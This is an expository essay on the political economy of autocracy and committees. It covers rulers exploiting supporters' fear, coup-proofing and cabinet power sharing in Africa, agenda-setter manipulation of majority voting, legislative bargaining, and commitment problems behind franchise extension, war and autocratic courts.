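The farmers' ruler can now treat the miners more harshly, which makes the miners more afraid of him. A miners' ruler could use that fear to take more from his own people, and then more from the farmers too, since he can always tax them 1 above the miners. The farmers therefore have more to fear from losing power, which lets their own ruler take more from them. Acemoglu calls the two rulers' exploitation "strategic complements", because when one ruler takes more, the other can too.

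The ruler can also spend money on his supporters, for example by building roads in farming areas. Suppose he spends an extra 1 per farmer on roads worth only 0.5 to each. The farmers will then tolerate a tax that is 0.5 higher, which lets him raise the miners' tax by 0.5 too, so he gets his money back. He therefore keeps building until the last road is worth only half of what it cost. If the farmers made up a tenth of the population instead of half, he would continue until it was worth a tenth, so a ruler with a narrower base wastes more on his supporters.

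Getting roads from their ruler doesn't leave his supporters better off. If a ruler from either group would give his own people roads worth 0.5 each, the farmers' ruler could raise their tax from 2 to 3.5. Counting the roads, they would lose 3 a year instead of 2. The roads also mean that farmers would lose more under a miners' ruler, who would build nothing for them and tax them 4.5.

### How this differs from the bribe nobody collects

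In the two-group kleptocracy model, everyone knows that democracy will follow the ruler's fall, and he survives because he could bribe one group to abandon the other. The farmers' ruler has no chance to make a counter-offer, so he falls once the farmers turn against him. He can keep their support without soldiers or a full treasury because they think his successor might be a miner.

Patient groups force the kleptocrat to cut his taxes, but patient farmers are easier to rob because they care more about the years of harm a hostile successor would do them. If the farmers' discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9, their ruler can take 4.5 from each of them instead of 2.

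The two rulers also depend on the weakness of different institutions. If an orderly succession cut the farmers' chance of losing power from 50% to 10%, their tax would fall from 2 to 0.4. If the law made every ruler tax both groups equally and spend nothing on favours, the farmers would have no reason to fear a miner and would refuse to pay anything. A rule about succession wouldn't help the kleptocrat's subjects, who already know that something better would replace him.

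### Who got roads in Kenya

Padró i Miquel later helped to test part of this theory in *The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues, 2015), a study of road building in Kenya, where roads took about 15% of the development budget and the president's office controlled the decisions. Colonial officials had drawn the district boundaries along ethnic lines, and a single ethnic group made up most of the population in 38 of the 41 districts, so the researchers could see which groups got the roads.

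Kenya also changed presidents and political systems at different times. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, turned a multiparty democracy into a one-party state in 1969. Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, took over when Kenyatta died in 1978 and allowed multiparty elections again in 1992. Mwai Kibaki, another Kikuyu, won the election of 2002. Burgess and colleagues could therefore compare the same district with and without a president from its own group, and the same president with and without opposition parties.

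They divided each district's share of road spending by its share of the population, so that 1 means exactly the national average per head. The table shows how much higher this figure was in districts that shared the president's ethnicity, after allowing for differences in population, economic activity and location:

| | Under autocracy | Under democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Road spending, 1963–2011 | 1.72 | 0.40 |
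| Length of new paved road, 1964–2002 | 4.26 | 1.88 |

Neither figure for democracy is significantly different from zero. The estimate for paved roads is imprecise, though, so Moi or Kenyatta may still have favoured their own districts considerably while opposition parties were legal.

The president's districts might have got more roads because they were busier. To check this, Burgess and colleagues worked out where the roads would have gone if planners had always connected the towns with the largest populations and the shortest distances between them. This hypothetical network was as long as the real one but was not biased towards the president's districts under either political system.

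The road spending results fit the model's predictions about favours. The Kalenjin districts received about half the average before Moi took power and nearly three times the average afterwards, while spending in the Kikuyu districts fell sharply. So a group had good reason to worry about losing the presidency. In the researchers' simplified version of the model, democracy helps by limiting how much more a president can spend on one group than on the average citizen. His supporters then fear the other side less, so he can't take as much from them.

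But road spending doesn't measure what either president took from his own supporters. A president who cared more about his own people would have built the same roads. The distinctive claim of the politics of fear is that favoured groups are barely better off than they would be if they risked a change of ruler, and we can't tell from road budgets whether that was true.

Anderson and Francois, in *Reservations and the Politics of Fear*, come closer to testing fear itself. In rural India, some villages must choose their leader from a disadvantaged group. Members of that group can then replace a bad leader without letting a rival group in. In the farmers' case, that would mean a γ of 1 and a tax of zero. Anderson and Francois found that reserving the post improved how villages were governed, but only when the group was neither very strong nor very weak. A very strong group probably had little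 fear of losing office already. Acemoglu stresses competition instead, and notes that a reserved post can make government worse where there is too little competition.

### Rulers who prefer a civil war to a coup

In the model, the farmers act as one, and the miners are harmless as long as the farmers stay loyal. A real ruler often shares power with allies from other groups who helped him win it and have their own followers in the army. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) argues that neither side can convince the other that it won't use its soldiers to seize power. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, and the ruler may remove his allies, along with the rest of their ethnic group, before they remove him.

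Excluding a group makes a coup harder, because its members lose access to the palace and the barracks, but it also gives them a reason to rebel. Suppose that keeping an ally's group in government carries a 10% chance of a successful coup each year. Excluding it cuts that chance to 2% but brings a 30% chance of a civil war, which the rebels would have a 10% chance of winning. The ruler's risk of losing power falls from 10% to 5%, while the country's risk of civil war rises from zero to 30%. He is better off excluding the group, although almost everyone else is worse off.

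According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Roessler's later book on the subject, bringing more groups into government lowers the risk of civil war but leaves less for the allies already there, who are then more likely to attempt a coup.

Roessler tested the argument by combining data on which ethnic groups held power in sub-Saharan Africa with his own records of who had plotted coups and rebellions. He found that rulers were significantly more likely to exclude their former co-conspirators' ethnic groups than other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, the excluded groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the government. The purge may not have caused all of that increase, since a ruler is most likely to expel allies who are already turning against him.

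Kenya had a milder version of this. Moi governed at first with both Kikuyu and Kalenjin support. After Kikuyu officers attempted a coup in 1982, he built a new alliance without them and quickly put Kalenjin loyalists in charge of the army, the police and the security services.

### Why so many groups have a seat in the cabinet

If rulers usually kept power for their own group, we would expect its members to dominate their cabinets. To test this, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013) traced the ethnicity of more than 90% of about 4,000 ministers in 15 African countries, from independence to 2004. Their study, *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, was published in *Econometrica* in 2015.

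Cabinets were surprisingly representative. A group with an extra 10% of the population had about 7.7% more of the cabinet posts. The leader's group got a bonus of about 11% of the posts. In an average cabinet of 25, that is the leader's own post and slightly less than two others. The pattern was similar for the most powerful posts, such as defence and finance, where the leader's group got about 21% extra, which is less than one post on top of the leader's own.

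The main exception was Liberia, where descendants of freed American slaves made up 4% of the population and held about half the cabinet until a coup in 1980. Francois and colleagues attribute this to the group's military and economic support from abroad.

These figures contradict any model in which the winning group takes everything, including Padró i Miquel's, where the ruler spends nothing on the excluded group. Francois and colleagues explain them with two threats. A leader needs enough groups in government to deter the rest from starting a revolution, and he must give each minister enough to deter a coup. If plotters succeed with probability γ, a minister stays loyal as long as his income from office is at least γ times what he would receive as leader. If γ is 35%, their average estimate, a minister who would receive 20 a year as leader needs at least 7 a year from office.

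A minister from a large group needs slightly less to stay loyal than one from a small group. Taking over is worth less to him because he would have to share the spoils with more of his own people. Leaders therefore prefer allies from large groups. This also explains why a group's share of posts grows more slowly than its share of the population.

In this model, a leader who pays his ministers correctly never faces a coup. Francois and colleagues treat a leader's fall as an accident with an 11.5% chance of happening each year. The model therefore explains the makeup of a stable cabinet better than it explains the purges Roessler describes, which happen when allies can't trust such payments to last. An average over four decades can also hide a few years in which one group had nothing.

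The trade-off may be sharper for small groups. Manda (2024), in *Minority Presidents, Coups, Civil Wars and Patronage in Africa*, notes that coup attempts are as common against presidents from ethnic minorities as against those from the largest group, but succeed less often. Manda argues that minority presidents give more cabinet posts to their own people, accepting a higher risk of civil war to improve their chances of surviving a coup. They favour their own people less for posts such as finance and defence, where the public and other politicians would notice.

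The cabinet study and the road study both cover Kenya, and their results can be reconciled. Burgess and colleagues found that a district got more roads if it shared the president's ethnicity, and to a lesser extent the vice president's, but having a cabinet minister from the same group made no difference. A minister could receive the salary and other benefits of office while his district's roads went unpaved. So the leaders of other groups may have supported the president because he paid them, while his own group's voters had reason to support him because they had seen road building shift when the presidency changed hands.

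## Why do majority coalitions break up, and what can an agenda setter gain from it?

The members of a committee that divides money by majority vote can change sides without risking a coup, unlike the ministers in the cabinet model, and some pair of them can always gain by doing so. Whoever controls the order of the votes can use this to take nearly all the money, without bribes from outside the committee.

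### Why no majority is safe

Suppose Gina, Hugo and Ines have 99 units to divide, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Gina and Hugo agree on 50 for her and 49 for him. Ines, who has nothing, can offer Hugo 50 and keep 49, and both gain. Gina can then offer Ines 50 and keep 49. Hugo, now left out, can offer Gina 50 and keep 49, which restores the original division.

An equal split is no more stable. In any division of the 99 units, someone holds at least 33, and the other two can vote to take it from her and share it. So for every division, a majority prefers some other one. The *core* is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to change them would want to change. In this game the core is empty, so majority preferences run in a circle, or *cycle*.

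### From 33 to 98 in two votes

Gina is now the agenda setter, so she chooses which proposals come to a vote and in what order. The 99 units start out equally divided. Hugo and Ines compare each proposal only with the division it would replace, ignoring any later votes.

| Vote | Current division (Gina, Hugo, Ines) | Gina's proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 64, 35, 0 | Gina and Hugo |
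| 2 | 64, 35, 0 | 98, 0, 1 | Gina and Ines |

Hugo abandons Ines for 2 extra units and then loses all 35. Ines accepts 1 because she would otherwise get nothing, and Gina then ends the voting. If Hugo could also make proposals, he would offer Ines a better deal and the cycle would start again, so Gina's gain depends on only she being able to make proposals.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that this works for much more than dividing money. In his model, a policy is a point on a map, with, say, defence spending increasing from west to east and school spending from south to north. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. Unless the favourite points are arranged very symmetrically, every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy,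 and an agenda setter can move from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

The theorem needs at least two dimensions. If the only question is how much to spend on schools, the middle voter's favourite amount beats every other, so there is no cycle for the agenda setter to exploit. The agenda setter must also know the voters' preferences, and the voters must look only one vote ahead.

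McKelvey (1979), *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extends the result to preferences that need not depend on distance. They must only be continuous, so that a tiny change in policy never makes a sudden difference to a voter, and no two voters may have the same preferences in any small area of the map. McKelvey points out that an agenda can then reach even outcomes that everybody likes less than some available alternative. Gina's committee could also reach such an outcome. From 98, 0, 1, she could propose returning 96 units to the treasury and dividing the rest 0, 1, 2, which Hugo and Ines would support. She could then propose 1, 2, 0, which she and Hugo would support. After four majority votes, all three would have far less than the 33 units each they started with.

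### What foresight does for the voters

Hugo would not have voted for 64, 35, 0 if he had expected the second vote, but expecting it doesn't protect him. Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly two votes, and that Gina would seek Hugo's vote rather than Ines's if both would accept the same minimum offer.

If the first proposal fails, all three still have 33. Gina would then offer Hugo 34 in the last vote, he would accept, and Ines would end up with nothing. If the first proposal passes, Ines will have nothing before the last vote, but Gina will give her 1 for her support in that vote. Ines therefore votes for the first proposal, since she ends up with 1 instead of nothing. It passes over Hugo's objection, and Gina again finishes with 98.

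Hugo and Ines could each have kept 33 by refusing every offer, but Hugo can't commit to turning down an offer of 34 from Gina. She never has to make that offer, so it is another off-path threat.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show how general this is. Their agenda setter, here called the chair, has no vote and can't commit to future proposals, but she can choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. In their main example she ranks four policies W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. Z is in force at the start, and three members rank the policies as follows:

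| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Member 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Member 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three members prefer Z to W. Yet with three votes to come, the chair gets W. To see why, work out what would happen if the members held on to Z:

1. With one vote left, the chair would propose Y, and members 2 and 3 would pass it.
2. With two votes left, holding on to Z therefore means ending with Y. Members 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so the chair could get X.
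3. With three votes left, holding on to Z therefore means ending with X. Members 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so the chair can get W.

The agenda setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and members 1 and 3 vote for all three. Every member would have been better off if no one had voted for any proposal, but at each stage a different pair would have defected from an agreement to vote no.

Earlier research had suggested that far-sighted voters were fairly safe. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that a chair who must announce all her proposals in advance can't reach a policy that the starting one *covers*. Miller (2006) defines one policy as covering another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. The starting policy Z beats W, and it beats X, the only policy that W beats, so the chair can't reach W and must settle for X. Ali and colleagues find that this protection comes from the fixed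 agenda and disappears once the chair can adapt.

The chair's power requires what Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*, which means that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. They prove that this almost always holds when policies have three or more dimensions and voters prefer policies closer to their ideal, and always holds when the group is dividing money. When the group divides money by simple majority rule, three rounds of voting are enough for the chair to take everything, however many members there are. If the question is simpler, she can make it manipulable by bundling it with unrelated issues or local spending projects. She doesn't have to pay anyone in the end, because being able to is enough.

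The chair also needs a deadline. If voting can go on indefinitely, she gets only Y in the example. Members 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, but everyone knows that she would follow X with W, and members 2 and 3 prefer Y to W, so X fails. With a known last vote, she can stop at X, and members 1 and 3 accept W to avoid that outcome. Ali and colleagues suggest that a chair without a natural deadline has a reason to create one, for instance by manufacturing a crisis.

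Two of their assumptions help the chair. The first is that members vote individually. Ali and colleagues leave open how much a voting bloc would weaken her, but in the division of 99 units, a binding pact between Hugo and Ines would hold Gina to 33. The second is that the players know one another's preferences. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) studies a setter who keeps proposing until something passes, while each voter has private information about a condition that affects them all. When everyone is very patient and the information is very good, the setter can do as well as if she knew everything, provided no voter is much better informed than the rest. If one is, the setter's power depends on how far the voters' preferences differ.

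### When chance decides who proposes

Most legislatures don't give one person a permanent monopoly on proposals. In Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the others vote on the proposal without amending it. If a majority accepts, the division is final. If not, a proposer is again chosen at random, and each round of delay multiplies the money's value by a discount factor δ below 1.

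Suppose Gina proposes first and all three members are fully patient (δ = 1). If her proposal fails, each member is equally likely to propose next, so each can expect 33 on average. Hugo will therefore vote for a division that gives him 33. Gina keeps 66, two thirds of the total, and Ines gets nothing. Ines would offer Hugo more, but his vote ends the bargaining before she can. The core is still empty, and this majority holds together because the first accepted proposal is final.

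With *n* members, the proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 other votes and pays δ/*n* of the total for each. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011) give her share as

1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

In a committee of 101 fully patient members, the proposer keeps about 50.5% of the total, fifty supporters get about 1% each, and the other fifty members get nothing. Her share is smaller than the two-thirds she would keep in a committee of three, but it is 51 times an equal share rather than twice. Impatience helps her, because a member who dislikes waiting will accept less. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the proposer in a committee of three keeps 70%.

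This calculation assumes that members ignore the past. If they can reward and punish one another for earlier proposals, groups of five or more can sustain any division, including an equal one, if they are patient enough. They reject any other proposal, and the next proposer gives nothing to the member who made it. Under the condition in *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, the discount factor must exceed 0.875 for five members but only 0.515 for 101.

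The proposer's advantage also depends on the ban on amendments. According to Squintani's lecture *Models of Elections*, she keeps less under an *open rule*, which lets another member amend her proposal before the final vote. But Britz and Gersbach (2026) reanalysed the open-rule case in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found that delays tend to be longer, and divisions less equal, than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

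### Coalitions whose members can purge one another

A junta may have no rule that makes any agreement final. A majority can expel the minority, and a majority of those who remain can then expel somebody else. Tullock thought this would tend to continue until one man was left. In work that began in 2008, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model the process and find that it can stop much earlier.

Suppose four officers in a junta have 3, 4, 5 and 10 battalions. Any group with more than half of the junta's battalions can expel the rest, who lose their battalions and never return. The remaining officers divide the spoils in proportion to their battalions, so each wants to stay in the junta with as few partners as possible.

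Two officers can't share power for long if one is stronger, because the stronger has more than half of their joint battalions and can expel the weaker. If three officers have 3, 4 and 5 battalions, none has more than half of the 12, so none can take over alone. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he knows he would be expelled next. The three therefore stay together.

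The officers with 3, 4 and 5 battalions together have 12 of the junta's 22, so they can expel the officer with 10. He can't split them by offering one or two of them a partnership, because he would have more than half of the battalions in any such group and could then expel his partners. He is the least safe partner, so he is expelled first despite being the strongest. With only 2 battalions, he would have survived, because the officers with 2, 3 and 4 could have expelled the one with 5 and would have stayed together for the same reason as before.

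A promise not to purge an ally afterwards is not credible here, as in Roessler's account of rulers and their allies. But the same distrust that prevents pairs from forming keeps the group of three together. If the man with 10 battalions gives the weakest officer one more, the three officers then have 4, 4 and 5. The two with 4 can now expel the one with 5, and neither can then expel the other, since neither has more than half of their 8 battalions. The officer with 5 foresees this and won't help remove the strong man, whom the other two can't remove alone. The strong man therefore stays in power by arming an opponent. This simple version works only if the two weaker officers are exactly equal. With 4 and 4.1 battalions, the stronger would expel the weaker, and the original coalition would re-form.

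### Why real assemblies are fairly stable

Parliaments rarely reverse their decisions, though they would do so constantly if majority coalitions were as fragile as the examples suggest. Political scientists have offered several explanations.

Procedure is one explanation for why majority decisions can be stable. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, answered McKelvey by having the legislature vote on one dimension at a time. If members vote on defence spending alone and then on school spending alone, each vote has a stable middle position. Committees with separate subjects can have this effect, but their chairs can gain outsized power. Ali and colleagues cite findings by Berry and Fowler that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Fouirnaies that interest groups give more to legislators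 with procedural authority. Groups also choose their own institutions, as the political scientist William Riker noted and APSA's *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* repeats. A majority that dislikes the outcome can try to change the procedure, so procedure can't be the whole explanation.

Feld, Grofman and Miller offer another explanation. They show that voting moves outcomes towards the centre of the voters' preferences far more easily than away from it, and conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. An agenda setter who wants an extreme policy may need a long series of carefully chosen votes, while the opposition may need only one vote to bring the policy back.

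Miller's *uncovered set*, the policies that no other policy covers, gives a similar prediction. In the four-policy example, it contains X, Y and Z but not W, the policy the chair obtained. The uncovered set is therefore a better guide to what far-sighted members are likely to choose without such a chair than to what she can get from them.

Cycles in majority preferences may also be rare. Gerry Mackie has disputed Riker's view that they are common, but Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case.

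### What committees did in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can assign each committee member a favourite policy and so control whether a core exists. The classic study is Fiorina and Plott (1978), *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*. When there was a core, it predicted the committees' choices better than any of the rival theories from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. Without a core, the choices were still much less erratic than some theories implied. Results also differed considerably between high and low stakes, so experiments in which people have little to gain may be a poor guide to politics.

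Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, found that the core predicted decisions fairly accurately both under ordinary majority rule and under a closed rule, which lets one person block amendments. This success is limited because a core usually doesn't exist, as Plott and Rogerson note in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule: Dynamic Theories and Experimental Results*. McKelvey and Ordeshook, in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, add that some experiments hinted at problems when a committee has only a few alternatives.

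When the core is empty, the uncovered set can be used to predict outcomes. In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008) ran five-person experiments on computers and 35-person experiments on paper. Outcomes overwhelmingly fell in or near the uncovered set, and when the researchers shifted the set by changing participants' preferences, the outcomes shifted too. Committees still overturned their own decisions, but they found that the uncovered set limited how far committees strayed.

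Most political committees meet more than once. In Sauermann (2016), *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, committees made a series of decisions under two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences. Their choices drifted away from the core over time, and whether a core existed made no noticeable difference to their behaviour. A concern for fairness could explain both results. Later experiments, described in the University of Cologne's *New article in Journal of Experimental Political Science*, changed how fair the available policies were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. The results supported the view that voters care about more than their own payoff.

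Gina's task would be harder if Hugo and Ines cared about fairness. Her first step relies on Hugo betraying Ines for 2 units, and he would vote no if he thought each should get 33. She could offer him more, since she plans to take it back in the next vote, so a mild sense of fairness would not stop her. She would fail only if neither Hugo nor Ines would accept any offer at the other's expense.

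## When do bribes and threats fail because nobody believes them?

Hugo sold Gina his vote for 2 extra units and lost everything in the next vote. A target who looks further ahead than Hugo did, as the miners in the tax game might, expects the ruler to stop paying once the danger has passed. Even a ruler who is willing to pay for peace may therefore be unable to buy it. Economists call this the commitment problem. The kleptocrat who buys off one of two groups avoids part of this problem by paying the whole bribe in one period, but that works only if one period's money is enough.

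### Why a rare danger is hard to buy off

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) builds a theory of democratization on this problem. In its model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can revolt only in some periods, such as during a slump or after a lost war. When the poor can revolt, the elite can tax itself and give them the money, but only up to a certain rate, above which the rich would move their wealth into activities that nobody can tax. When the poor can't revolt, the elite gives them nothing.

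Suppose the limit is 10 a period and the discount factor is 0.9. A revolt would bring the poor 4 a period for ever, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40. Let *q* be the probability that any later period is dangerous. If the elite pays 10 whenever there is danger, the poor get 10 now and expect 10*q* in each later period, so the promise is worth

10 + 0.9 × 10*q*/(1 − 0.9) = 10 + 90*q*

If *q* is 0.2, the promise is worth 28 and the poor revolt. If *q* is 0.5, it is worth 55 and they accept, and the elite would need to pay only about 7.3 each time. The promise is worth exactly 40 when *q* is one third.

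An opposition that is seldom dangerous is harder to buy off than one that is often dangerous, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call perhaps paradoxical. The poor can make the elite pay only when the poor are dangerous, so the rarer those periods are, the less they can expect to collect. A ruler who keeps his opponents disorganized therefore makes his promises less believable on the few occasions when he needs them to be believed.

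The poor in the example would accept 4 in every period, and the elite would rather pay that than lose everything in a revolt. The deal fails because the elite would keep the 4 in the first quiet period.

### Giving away power instead of money

The elite can solve the problem by giving the poor the vote. The poor are the majority, so they will then tax the rich as heavily as they can in every period, quiet or not. That is worth 100 to them, so they don't revolt. The elite gives up 100 because the poor wouldn't believe a promise worth 40.

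Acemoglu and Robinson think that Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 because the poor would not have believed a promise of future redistribution. Riots came before the first two reforms, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The evidence fits less well with the rival explanation that the parties were competing for new voters. The Conservatives passed the 1867 reform, which increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs but by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong, and they lost the next election.

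Germany had Europe's largest socialist party, so the poor could threaten the elite often. Bismarck responded with a welfare state, and full democracy came only in 1919, as the model predicts. The contrast with Britain is less sharp than it seems, since all German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but their parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. Acemoglu and Robinson also cover France and Sweden, and they admit that the American evidence is more mixed.

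The example reveals a gap in the theory. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and the poor expect the elite to give them the vote the next time there is danger. Taking 10 now and waiting is then worth about 74 to them, far more than a revolt, so the elite can pay the 10 and keep the vote to itself, and could do the same next time. But if the poor expect the elite never to give way, they revolt. In the only equilibrium where people ignore past behaviour, both sides randomise, with the elite extending the vote in about one dangerous period in nine and the poor sometimes revolting. The simple prediction, that the elite gives way at the first sign of danger, holds only if *q* is below about 0.05. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected their article in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*.

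An elite can also share only part of its power. In a model by Castañeda Dower and colleagues, described in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), the elite chooses how often the poor set policy. With *q* at 0.2, the poor would need to set policy in only one quiet period in six for the offer to be worth 40. Castañeda Dower and colleagues apply the model to Russia, where in 1864 the Tsar responded to unrest by creating the *zemstvo*, a local body that could raise taxes and spend them on public services.

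### When one side is about to become weaker

The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) used the commitment problem to explain wars. Fighting destroys things, so some peaceful division should suit both sides better than war. But a side that expects to lose strength can't trust the other to respect the division afterwards.

Suppose a government and a rebel army dispute an income of 100 a year, worth 1,000 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A war would cost each side 100. The rebels have a 60% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 500 to them and 300 to the government. Both would do better with a deal that gave the rebels 55 a year, worth 550, and the government 45 a year, worth 450. But the government insists that the rebels hand in their weapons, which would cut their chance of winning to 10% and make fighting worth nothing to them. The government could then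 stop paying. The most it can give them before they disarm is this year's 100, which is less than the 500 they expect from war, so they fight.

A slow decline in strength is less likely to cause war. If the rebels' chance of winning will fall only from 60% to 55% by next year, fighting next year is worth 450, or 405 today. The rebels will wait if they get 95 this year, which the government can afford. War breaks out when a side's strength falls so fast that one period's income can't make up for the loss. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model face such a sudden drop whenever a dangerous period ends.

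The rebels could insist on keeping their weapons. Meng and colleagues, including Powell, reserve the term "power sharing" for deals like this, in which the ruler gives the other side a way to punish him if he cheats. By this definition, public jobs in Saudi Arabia are a pure transfer, since they give citizens no way to punish the monarchy. But people can also attack with the weapons they use to defend a deal. The Kurdish militia in northern Iraq could punish Baghdad for breaking its promises of autonomy, and when wars with the United States weakened Baghdad in 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used their army and government to become independent in all but name.

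A written constitution is less dangerous to the ruler, but he may be able to ignore it. In a 2021 model by Powell, the ruler can try to sabotage a power-sharing deal as it takes effect, and the other side refuses to sign if he is likely to succeed. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because promises to build institutions are least believable where institutions are weak. After the fall of Sudan's ruler in 2019, for example, the military promised elections within 39 months, but nobody could force it to keep the promise.

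### Why would a ruler carry out a costly threat?

A ruler's threats can also be hard to believe. Suppose he threatens to burn a province if it refuses to pay its tax of 3, but sending the troops would cost him 2 and recover nothing. Once the province has refused, he does better by leaving it alone. If the province knows this, his threat won't deter it.

A ruler with several provinces has more reason to punish one that refuses to pay, because the others are watching. Spending 2 on punishment is worthwhile if it keeps even one more province paying 3. But if the provinces decide in turn and everyone knows which is last, the ruler gains nothing by punishing the last one, so it doesn't believe his threat. Punishing the province before it would then deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first province, just as it does to cooperation when there is a known last year. The economist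 Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, after a chain that threatens to ruin its local competitors one town at a time.

The threat works again if the provinces are unsure of the ruler's character. Suppose a province that refuses to pay gains 3 if he leaves it alone and loses 9 if he burns it. It will pay if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 25%. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed, in a similar game, that a slight suspicion that the ruler enjoys revenge can be enough. Even a ruler who doesn't enjoy it will burn an early province so that later ones keep suspecting him. If there is only one province, it must believe the chance that he is vengeful is above 25% before it pays, but if five provinces decide in turn, a chance of one in a thousand makes the first one pay.

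This reputation weakens towards the end, when few provinces remain and the ruler has less reason to keep up the pretence. It disappears the first time he lets a refusal go unpunished. It also depends on the provinces acting one by one. If all five refused on the same day, he would lose 10 by burning them and have no other provinces left to deter.

A reputation can also make promises believable. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson let the poor respond to how the elite has behaved in the past. When *q* is 0.2, the elite can raise the value of its promise from 28 to 40 by adding a payment of about 1.7 in every quiet period. In present value during a quiet period, keeping this promise costs the elite about 32. Breaking it costs about 64, because the poor stop trusting the elite and it has to extend the vote when danger returns. The elite therefore keeps its word.

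If danger arises in only one period in twenty, the elite must pay about 3 in every quiet period. Keeping the promise then costs 33 and breaking it costs 31, because the punishment is far off. The elite would break its promise, and the poor know this, so they don't believe it. Reputation can therefore make a promise believable when the opposition is fairly weak, but not when it is almost always harmless.

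### A ruler who divides his own supporters

A ruler who cuts his targets off from one another prevents them from learning whether he keeps his word, so he can't build a reputation for doing so. Myerson (2008) shows in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* how this harms a ruler who isolates his own supporters.

In his numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year and a challenger appears about once every five years. Each side's chance of winning depends on how many captains fight for it, and fighting costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, the odds are even, and each captain will fight only if he can expect 2.5 a year for as long as his leader rules. The ruler therefore pays them 75 a year and keeps 15.

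If the ruler pays his captains after a victory, he keeps 15 a year, which is worth 100 to him after allowing for delay and the risk of losing a later battle. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. The captains expect him to cheat, so none of them fights for him.

Now suppose the captains meet regularly, hear about it when he cheats any one of them, and can depose him at once. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, so he pays and they fight. Myerson calls such a body a strong court. In a weak court, the captains learn that he has cheated but can only desert him at the next battle. The table shows how large a rival force each kind of ruler can face and still find anyone willing to fight for him:

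| How the ruler deals with his captains | Largest rival force |
|---|---|
| Alone with each, so only those he cheats desert him | 12 |
| Through a weak court | 16 |
| Through a strong court | 38 |

A ruler without a strong court can't compete with rulers who have one, because they will recruit 30 captains each. If he keeps his captains apart, he can safely cheat them, so they won't risk their lives for him. Myerson suggests that a clandestine group such as al-Qaeda similarly needs a secure base where its members can meet their leaders and one another.

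The court protects only people its members regard as their own, and Myerson notes that a leader may cheat outsiders without damaging his reputation at court. A ruler can therefore keep a few dozen supporters united and still set everyone else against one another.

Myerson mentions that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorized their own courts, sowing so much suspicion that nobody could organize against them. He treats them as exceptions, arguing that nobody who foresaw this terror would have helped them take power. That may be true of their rise, but it does not protect supporters who failed to foresee it. The result applies to rulers who still need people to fight for them willingly.

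The English Crown is a common example of a ruler who gained from limits on his own power. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament approved the Crown's budgets one year at a time and controlled military funding. According to an article from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the government could then borrow far more, at much lower interest, because lenders were confident of repayment. The article adds that this confidence wasn't the only cause, since secure property rights also helped the economy grow.

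### Do parties and councils keep dictators in power?

Many modern dictators have parties, legislatures and advisory councils. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that these help a dictator survive because they let his allies check on him. Suppose he has promised his allies half of the country's oil income, and one year they receive 10 instead of the usual 50. If they can't see the accounts, they don't know whether the price of oil fell or he stole the money. If they do nothing, he may steal every year, but if they rebel, they might bring down an honest partner. A council that sees the accounts can tell which happened, so an honest dictator can survive a bad year.

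The allies must also be able to rebel if the figures show that the ruler cheated. Once he becomes much stronger than they are, the council can still expose him but can't punish him. In an earlier working paper, Boix and Svolik (2009) disagree with Myerson about where the threat of rebellion comes from. In Myerson's court, it comes from shared expectations, because each captain deserts if he expects the others to. Boix and Svolik think it depends on the allies' real political opportunities to rebel.

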